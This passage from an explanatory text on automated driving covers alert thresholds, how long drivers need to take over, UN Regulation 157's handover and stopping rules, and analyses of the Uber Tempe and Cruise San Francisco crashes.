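An early warning gives the operator more time to respond. If a car reports that its radar is weakening a minute before the radar fails, the driver can put down a book and look at the road. The threshold rule supports a lower threshold for this warning than for a request to take the wheel, because looking up unnecessarily does much less harm than taking over unnecessarily.

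Wickens and Colcombe provide some evidence for low thresholds. They ran one experiment with an alert that missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts per 80 aircraft, and another with a lower threshold that missed 4 and gave 16 false alerts. Each experiment had 12 pilots. With the lower threshold, pilots were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, though up to about a second slower in some conditions. Their average tracking error was also about 11% smaller, perhaps because they trusted the alert enough to stop watching the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and they warned against extending the result to much lower thresholds, since about 70% of their alerts were still true.

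That figure may explain why a loose threshold helped these pilots while a strict one worked best in the simulated plant. In the plant experiments, many people began to ignore alarms when half or more were false. With early warnings of rare failures, the false share would usually be well over half. Early warnings are also more likely to be false than late ones, because the problem may go away. Kass explains in *Unnecessary alarms* that drivers judge a collision alarm partly by how they expect the situation to develop, so they see it as unnecessary if they think the conflict will resolve itself. A driver who is correctly warned about a weak radar could take the warning for a false alarm if the radar then lasts the whole journey.

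The machine can act on early evidence of a malfunction without involving the operator. If a car calculates a 5% chance that its radar is faulty, it can slow down and increase its following distance. The driver loses a little time and may not notice if the radar is working, but has more time to respond to the eventual takeover request if it is faulty.

### Waiting for confirmation

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether the signal persists. Many industrial and aircraft monitors count how often a reading crosses the threshold and confirm a fault only when the count is high enough. *Finite-Horizon Reliability-Oriented Synthesis of Cumulative Up/Down-Counter Fault-Confirmation Monitors* (2026) describes how engineers judge such counters by their false alarms, missed alarms and delay.

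Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second, and random noise pushes 1% of them over the threshold. An alarm triggered by any single reading would give a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring three such readings in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 28 hours, provided that the noise affects each reading independently, and would delay the alarm by only 0.2 seconds. That delay is well worth accepting when the operator has ten seconds to respond, but a longer delay can use up all the time the operator has.

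### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

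| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between those two predictions |
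| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, with no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This was a silent failure, since no part had broken and the system reported no fault during the trip.

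Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system would verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber expected the operator to recognise the emergency without an alert. If the danger remained after the second and braking within the system's limits could not prevent the collision, the car would only sound the alert and begin to slow gently. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

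The operator started looking down towards her phone 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked after the collision. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages, which Bainbridge had warned about 35 years before the crash.

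The lost second mattered for braking. By a rough calculation from the report's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Any lag in the brakes would have used up the margin of roughly one metre, but the car would have hit her far more slowly. Uber limited its system to gentler braking and had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever that system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them.

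An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would hardly have helped the operator, who looked up almost immediately afterwards anyway. The system had useful evidence earlier, when the classification started to change 5.2 seconds before the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took control 3 seconds later. This single response suggests that she could have reacted in time to an alert about the unstable classification. But she might have stopped responding to such alerts if the classification changed often on ordinary trips, and the NTSB's timeline of the crash does not show how often it did.

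Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable for braking. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, and needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. A needless beep does far less harm, so by the threshold rule the system should have alerted the operator at a much lower probability of danger than it needed for emergency braking. Uber's design instead suppressed both for the same one-second period.

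## How long a person needs to take over

Estimates of how long a person needs to take over can range from a few seconds to more than half a minute, depending on which moment in the takeover researchers time. Uber's operator took 3 seconds to respond to an earlier alert on the Tempe trip, but that figure doesn't measure how well she drove afterwards.

### From looking up to steady driving

Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input with the brake or steering. That input comes after the driver has looked up and put hands on the wheel, but often well before the driving is steady again. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10% of its travel. Smaller movements may be accidental or may only steady the car. Many later experiments use the same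 thresholds.

Hands on the wheel are easier to detect but reveal less about whether a driver is ready to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026; first published online July 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because they do it by reflex. A carmaker that timed only how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel would get nearly the same result on an empty road as in dense traffic, where drivers need longer to decide what to do.

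Researchers also tend to measure the time budget until the car would reach the obstacle. A driver with a budget of 7 seconds who brakes after 3 has 4 seconds left to avoid the crash. These budgets are therefore not directly comparable with the ten seconds in Regulation 157, during which the car still drives itself.

### Fast takeovers and rough driving

Gold and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a motion simulator. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in the driver's lane, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same road by hand, without a warning. The analysis covered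 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

Drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. Those given 7 seconds braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. The drivers with less time reacted faster but took over less well. They braked more often and checked their mirrors less, and three of the 15 came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

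Both groups had ignored the road, and they drove much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Their peak acceleration, a measure of how close the tyres came to losing grip, averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.7 with 7, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically reliable, but even the automated group with 7 seconds manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers with 5.

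Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was always empty, but some of these quick takeovers could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot. Seven seconds nevertheless became a common time budget in later experiments, which often cite this study.

### How long the driving takes to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 people aged 28 to 67 driving on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, so drivers could learn to expect it. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

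In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds. The corrections then increased sharply and the car wandered more in its lane. Both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The drivers' gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds after handovers triggered by inattention, but was steadier when they could predict the handover.

Merat and colleagues did not compare the figures with the same people's ordinary driving, so "settled" only means that the measures had stopped changing. It does not mean that the car was out of control for the 40 seconds before that. The quiet first 10 seconds are also hard to interpret, because the automation had probably left the car well centred, with little to correct. But the results suggest that a driver who meets another hazard 15 seconds after taking over may be less able to deal with it than the takeover time implies.

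A car at 130 km/h covers 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds, so a sudden failure will rarely leave enough time for the driver to settle completely. The time to stabilise in the timing condition therefore has to mean something shorter, such as the time to complete the braking or lane change that the situation requires. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), reports that some drivers collided or had critical moments after taking over, though drivers in purely manual driving did so to a similar extent. UDV recommends that functions such as emergency braking stay available to help after the takeover.

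### Drivers who set their own pace

Many takeovers will not be emergencies. A car approaching its exit can issue a takeover request early and let the driver choose when to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied 26 drivers in a simulator who took over with no hazard ahead, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Reading made their responses slower and more variable. Overall, they took substantially longer than drivers in the published experiments, most of which used urgent situations.

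*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) reports takeover times for 26 simulator drivers in similar conditions. The median was 4.56 seconds, and the times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds. The researchers had told the drivers to take over only when they felt it was safe, so a long time was not a failure. A driver who adjusts the seat and checks the mirrors before taking the wheel is using the time well, but the car can allow this only if it detects the problem early enough.

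The same paper describes one of the few tests on a public road, in which twelve other drivers used Autopilot in a Tesla on two English motorways. Their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, about a third shorter than in the simulator, and the slowest was 15.41 seconds.

The shorter times may be due mainly to the drivers and the test setup rather than the road itself. The Tesla drivers had taken extra driver training, remained responsible for watching a Level 2 system, and sat beside a safety driver. They could take over by braking or turning the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a screen. In both settings, drivers were asked to hand over or take back control every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had little time to become absorbed in anything else.

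Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators are a good guide to relative effects, partly because the simulator and road times correlated strongly. However, they had first sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest, which makes almost any two sets correlate strongly. The correlation therefore measures how similar the two distributions are in shape, and does not show that a person who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

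Takeover times in manufacturers' records are even shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an average of 0.84 seconds for Google's professional test drivers over 272 failures. Professional test drivers watch the road as part of their job, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

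### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 mean takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

The mean takeover time depends heavily on which situations the experimenters chose. In one of the fastest cases, people braked for a bright red stop sign, and in the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown. More than half of the 520 averages came from highly urgent situations, where the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. People take longer when they have more time, so a short average may only show that the experimenters gave drivers very little time.

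Comparisons within the same study are more informative because only one condition changes. The table gives the average effects Zhang and colleagues found.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and having no other task | 1.19 s slower |
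| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A request that the driver can anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of warning each come from five studies or fewer.

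When a driver is doing another task, whether their hands are occupied seems to affect takeover time most. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. UDV also found slight delays when drivers were so absorbed in a task that they found it hard to stop.

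Drivers have more to understand before acting when traffic is heavier. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density.

Age has no clear effect in the combined results, even though some of the studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks. The effect might also depend on urgency. Körber and colleagues found almost no difference in an urgent situation. But in an unhurried experiment also listed in the review, Li and colleagues (2018) found that older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger people 3.61.

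The effect of fatigue is harder to judge because many studies did not record it, so Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their analysis. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers had 5 seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, more often chose the wrong first response and had a higher risk of crashing. A long, uneventful automated drive can cause this kind of fatigue, but most experiments are too short to produce much of it.

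Practice effects suggest that the published average takeover times are too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and people take over about a second faster the second time. An owner may drive for months before the first unplanned request, with no practice session beforehand. Zhang and colleagues think carmakers would gain more from training drivers than from inventing new warning signals, since sound and vibration already work about equally well.

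Simulators may instead lengthen the times, because people who cannot get hurt may feel less need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so the direction of the effects in the table is more trustworthy than their exact size.

### Why the slowest drivers set the requirement

In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side because they can't be less than zero seconds, but some people take very long to respond.

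A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose, for illustration, that the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. Then

*takeover time = 2.5 × e^(0.5z)*

where *z* is a value from the standard bell curve. The mean is 2.8 seconds. For the 99th percentile, *z* is 2.33 and the time is 8.0 seconds, so one person in a hundred needs more than three times the median.

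The table shows how many people would need longer than each time budget to take over. The budget covers only the time until the driver must be in control, so any manoeuvre needs extra time. The last column raises the median takeover time to 3.15 seconds by applying the proportional effect of holding a device from Zhang and colleagues' statistical model.

| Time available to take over | Share who need longer | Share who need longer while holding a device |
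|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| 7 seconds | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 15 seconds | 0.02% | 0.09% |

Holding a device adds only 0.65 seconds to the median takeover time, but it nearly quadruples the share of people who need more than 10 seconds. In a fleet that issues a million takeover requests a year, the number of takeovers that last more than 10 seconds would rise from about 2,800 to about 10,400.

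The shape of the curve matters just as much. With an ordinary bell curve that had the same mean and standard deviation, only about one person in a million would be expected to need more than 10 seconds. The two curves look similar near the middle, where nearly all the measurements are, so it is hard to tell them apart with a small experiment.

Measuring the slowest takeovers directly takes far more people than most experiments have. With 15 drivers, as in Gold and colleagues' 5-second group, the chance of including at least one from the slowest 1% is only 14%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one takeover longer than 10 seconds, an experiment would need almost 1,100 people.

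The real tail could be worse than in this example. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 averages better than a bell curve, but individual drivers' times may not follow the same curve. Experimenters also tend to leave people who never respond out of the average, because those people have no takeover time. The curve does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep or fainted, and no time budget is long enough for that person. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot establish which budget is safe. They found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

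### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Liang and colleagues' review lists experiments whose recommended takeover times range from 5 to 15 seconds. The experimenters tested different situations and had different aims. Wan and Wu recommended 10 seconds as safe and efficient, whereas the older people Yin and Pan tested preferred 45 seconds over 15 because it felt more comfortable.

Drivers can learn what to expect from a fixed time budget, and an examiner can check it with a stopwatch. It also does not depend on software to judge the driver's condition from a camera image. But the same budget has to cover a rested driver on an empty road and a tired one in dense traffic.

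The review recommends an adaptive budget instead:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer*

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver has taken control. The car would predict the takeover time from factors such as the driver's gaze and hand position and the surrounding traffic. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, using the time budgets that earlier experimenters had recommended. Most of the budget therefore comes after the driver's first input, although researchers have mostly tried to predict the time before it.

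An experiment published in November 2025 tried to find the best buffer to add to a driver's predicted takeover time. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. They always had 7 seconds to avoid a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but drivers braked harder and felt more in danger in denser traffic. They did best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, and they generally wanted more than 7 seconds in total. The researchers propose a buffer of 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer.

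The experiment is weaker evidence for these numbers than it seems. Every driver had 7 seconds, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds, and they may have done well because they were more skilled or had less traffic around them. The experiment did not test whether giving a slow driver more time produces the same improvement, and it could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

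The proposed rule also, oddly, gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one at 3.1 would get only 8.40. The rule came 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the budgets the drivers said they wanted, but those drivers never experienced the rule. Liang and colleagues call this a preliminary validation and want tests in which the budget changes.

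Prediction errors are a more serious problem. If the car predicts that the driver will need 2 seconds to take over, it allows 8.35 seconds for both the takeover and the manoeuvre. If the driver actually needs 8 seconds, only 0.35 seconds remain for the manoeuvre. An adaptive system is most likely to fail the slowest drivers, because a driver who is unusually slow for no visible reason is the hardest to predict.

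The main argument for shortening a time budget is that a very early request can do harm. The review describes an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows and then decline, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm or lose their sense of urgency. But the curve is a sketch rather than a fit to data, and the predicted decline is only moderate, with safety still high. Wu and colleagues compared budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds in an experiment and recommended the longest.

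Giving a driver too little time to take over can cause a crash, while giving too much mostly causes annoyance and some loss of attention. It therefore seems safest to set a fixed minimum time, which the car may extend when it predicts a slow takeover but never shorten when it predicts a fast one.

Neither kind of budget can give the driver more time when a system fails suddenly. Liang and colleagues intend their method for situations that are not time-critical. A car could still use the same predictions before anything goes wrong. For example, if the driver is holding a tablet in dense traffic, the car could ask them to put it away so that a later takeover would need less time.

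## Carrying out the handover and stopping if nobody responds

United Nations Regulation 157 gives the driver time to respond to a takeover request by requiring the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it may begin to stop by itself, unless the failure is severe. The regulation also specifies what the driver should see, hear and feel during that time, and what the driver must do before the car gives up control.

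### The first ten seconds

In the opening section's example, a car is travelling at 130 km/h and the person in the driver's seat is reading when the front radar fails. The car issues the takeover request as soon as it detects the failure. The display shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, accompanied by a sound, a vibration or both. A light near the driver's line of sight, steady while the system was driving, changes colour or starts to flash.

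A film playing on the car's own screen stops at the same moment. This rule covers only the car's built-in displays, not a phone or a book. The car must also operate the wipers, demister and lights as needed so that the driver can see the road.

Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or short jerks of the brakes, and it must stay at that level until the request ends. The car keeps steering and controlling its speed throughout. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for instance because traffic ahead has stopped. It should avoid starting an ordinary lane change that would overlap with the request, since the driver would then take over between two lanes.

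If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre. The rule sets only the earliest start, so a manufacturer can allow more time. The picture changes again, for example to flashing red, and the hazard lights come on. The car then slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car cannot move again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

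After a severe failure, the car need not wait and may brake harder, so the driver may be taking over a car that is already slowing sharply.

### When the car gives up control

To avoid leaving nobody steering, the regulation lets the system switch off only when the driver is holding the wheel, although manufacturers may use other strategies after a severe failure. A driver holding the wheel can take over by braking, accelerating, or steering against the system with enough force. The system also has an off switch, which must have some protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press.

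During a takeover request, the driver can take back control by holding the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car must detect at least one sign that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly in ways that suit the driving task. If the driver grips the wheel with one hand while still reading, the car should keep steering. It can hand over once the driver looks up at the road.

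If the driver brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel, the car slows down, but the system continues to steer and issues a takeover request. This makes sense, because a driver who is braking may not be steering, but the behavior is easy to misunderstand. *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*, a UK Government call for evidence from August 2020, said that pressing the brake would not slow the car at all, and gave this as a reason to educate drivers.

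The attentiveness check shows where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the scene. A driver who grabs the wheel and looks ahead after 2 seconds can end the handover then and lose the remaining 8 seconds of automated driving. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment took over about that quickly when they had little time, and many then drove roughly. Waiting for better evidence of understanding might prevent some of this, but the car would also have to refuse control to some drivers who were ready.

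The regulation requires automatic emergency braking and stability control to stay on after the handover, and it allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually. It prohibits the car from switching automatically to a lesser assistance system that keeps steering or controlling the speed, probably because the driver might not realise which tasks the car was still doing.

If the car is braking or swerving to avoid a collision, it may also delay the handover until the danger has passed. It may weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a startled swerve towards a lorry in the next lane.

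### Keeping the driver available

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep, so the car has to monitor the driver whenever the system is active. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless, in the last 30 seconds, at least two separate signs have each shown that the driver is available. The regulation's examples include blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. The manufacturer chooses the signs and has to justify them with evidence.

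The car must immediately give a distinctive warning when it no longer detects two such signs, or when it can no longer monitor two of them, for instance because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes and the other measures are not enough. If the warning lasts 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a takeover request.

A person reading a book easily passes this test, since readers blink and turn pages. Being available is a much lower standard than being attentive, and the driver has to be attentive only when taking over. The listed signs are also weak evidence of whether the driver's hands are free, which strongly affects takeover time.

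The time limits can add up to about a minute. Suppose a driver faints at 130 km/h just after the car has detected both signs. In the slowest case the rules allow, 30 seconds pass before the car starts the warning, 15 more before the takeover request and 10 more before the car starts to brake. Braking takes another 9 seconds. The car would travel about 2.1 km in those 64 seconds with an unconscious driver. A good camera should detect closed eyes much sooner, and the car may start the warning at any time. The delay is dangerous only if the car meets a problem it cannot handle alone.

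### How far the car travels

If the car keeps a constant speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels

*distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)*

with *v* in metres per second. The table compares the result with the shortest distance ahead at which the regulation allows the car's sensors to detect other road users reliably. Totals may differ by a metre because of rounding.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total | Minimum sensor range |
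|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The car covers most of its stopping distance while waiting for the driver to respond, so slowing down early shortens that distance considerably. If a car at 130 km/h brakes gently during the request, at 1 m/s², it slows to 94 km/h after 10 seconds and stops after 396 metres instead of 524. The driver also takes over at a lower speed.

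The total is several times the minimum sensor range. At 130 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in just over 4 seconds. If its sensors first detect a stationary lorry at that distance, the car would hit it well before the 10 seconds were up. The car therefore has to deal with a sudden obstacle itself rather than rely on a takeover request. The minimum sensor ranges allow for this. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, so a range of 150 metres leaves the car about half a second to react.

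The car must still avoid obstacles during a takeover request. In the opening example, the traffic queue is 480 metres ahead when the radar fails. If the driver did nothing and the car waited 10 seconds before braking at 4 m/s², without regard to the queue, it would hit the last vehicle at about 68 km/h. To prevent this, the car must detect the queue with its remaining sensors and brake in time, whether or not the driver has responded.

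The regulation is most exact about vehicles that cut in. Once the other vehicle is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the car must be able to avoid a collision if

*time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

The fraction is the time needed for braking at 6 m/s² to remove the difference in speed before the two vehicles touch, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. For example, if the car is travelling at 130 km/h and a van moves in front of it at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 13.9 metres per second and the limit is 1.5 seconds. The car must avoid the van if the gap is more than about 21 metres, but only if the van keeps its speed and the van's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

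The car's duties toward pedestrians are weaker. Up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only needs ways to reduce the chance of a collision. Pedestrians are not allowed on these roads, but people sometimes get out of broken-down cars.

### Where to stop

The minimum risk manoeuvre should end wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. The regulation lists possible stopping places, including the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane. A car that cannot change lanes by itself has to stop in its own lane.

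The first version of the regulation only allowed the vehicle to stop in its lane. Carmakers had argued for lane changes while the text was a draft, and the British delegate supported them, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations forum allowed lane changes in 2022, along with the higher speed limit that depends on them.

The British government was concerned that a stationary car could cause a crash. Under its proposed test for self-driving cars, a car must not put itself in a position where it would be the cause of a collision. Its 2020 call for evidence described a car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver has ignored the takeover request, and is then hit from behind. The government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) accepted that stopping in lane is a risk to vehicles approaching from behind. It treated the manoeuvre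 as a last resort and proposed a legal duty on drivers to respond to takeover requests, so that cars would rarely have to stop this way.

Such a duty would help with drivers who could respond but would rather keep watching a film, but not with a driver who has fainted or a severe failure that makes the car stop before the driver has time to react. Many respondents to the call for evidence also had doubts. *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), the Department for Transport's summary of the 186 responses, reports that several respondents argued that a car unable to change lanes could not match a competent and careful driver. Some wanted the car to call the emergency services automatically if it stayed stopped for too long.

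The government has nevertheless accepted the general approach. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should meet the threshold for self-driving. The agency still reviews each approval before the government lists the car as self-driving.

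Moving to the shoulder avoids leaving the car in traffic, but the lane change carries its own risk, and the regulation allows somewhat more of it than in an ordinary lane change. The car may force an approaching driver to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with the usual 3.0 m/s². When moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane, it may also leave a smaller gap, equal to the distance it travels in half a second instead of a full second. The car must normally wait 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before changing lanes, and it must replace the hazard lights with the indicator during the lane change.

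Before moving onto a shoulder that appears empty, the car must also allow for a possible vehicle approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h faster than the car itself, whichever is slower. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line.

The car is not allowed to change lanes if a fault makes doing so unsafe. A car that has lost its rear sensors, for example, may have to stop in its own lane even if the shoulder beside it is empty. Cars with the most serious failures are therefore the most likely to stop in traffic.

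### The Cruise crash

Stopping at the roadside can also cause harm if the car has misjudged its situation. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released an investigation report that includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

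The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver struck her in the next lane and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi began to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

The fallback would have worked if the taxi had stayed there, but the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

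The taxi had detected the collision but misjudged where it had been hit. The software located an impact using the tracked positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the taxi that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

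The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was despite the wrong response. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent found that the root cause of the movement was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, and that the map error contributed.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states", from a minor defect that allowed the taxi to finish its shift to a total loss of automated driving, which required a quick stop in lane. The taxi was not in any of these states before the crash, and its misjudgment of the impact was a silent failure, meaning the system did not detect its own error.

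A wheel monitor designed for a different problem finally stopped the taxi. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, and one wheel began to turn out of step with the others. After 5.8 seconds the difference was large enough to put the taxi into a degraded state, and it slowed to a halt. The taxi's software had not identified the cause, although her legs were in view of a camera on its left side throughout. Without the wheel monitor, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

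Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the decision to let the taxi move without human approval. Remote staff connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has established where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath it. The industry calls the end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

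Cruise had a reason to get stopped cars moving quickly, because its taxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents influenced the design. But blocking a city lane for a few minutes does far less harm than driving with a person under the car, so by the threshold rule, even a small chance that someone is there justifies waiting. The choice is harder on a motorway, where another vehicle could hit the stationary car at high speed.

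The European rules for driverless vehicles might not have prevented the second movement. They allow a manufacturer to rely on the vehicle's own checks before it moves again, and those checks failed in San Francisco. Requiring an operator's approval after any collision would be safer if the operator could see under the car or send someone to look.

Cruise then failed to report clearly what had happened. In meetings with regulators the next day, its staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in early November.

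## Returning an aircraft to its pilots in a controllable state

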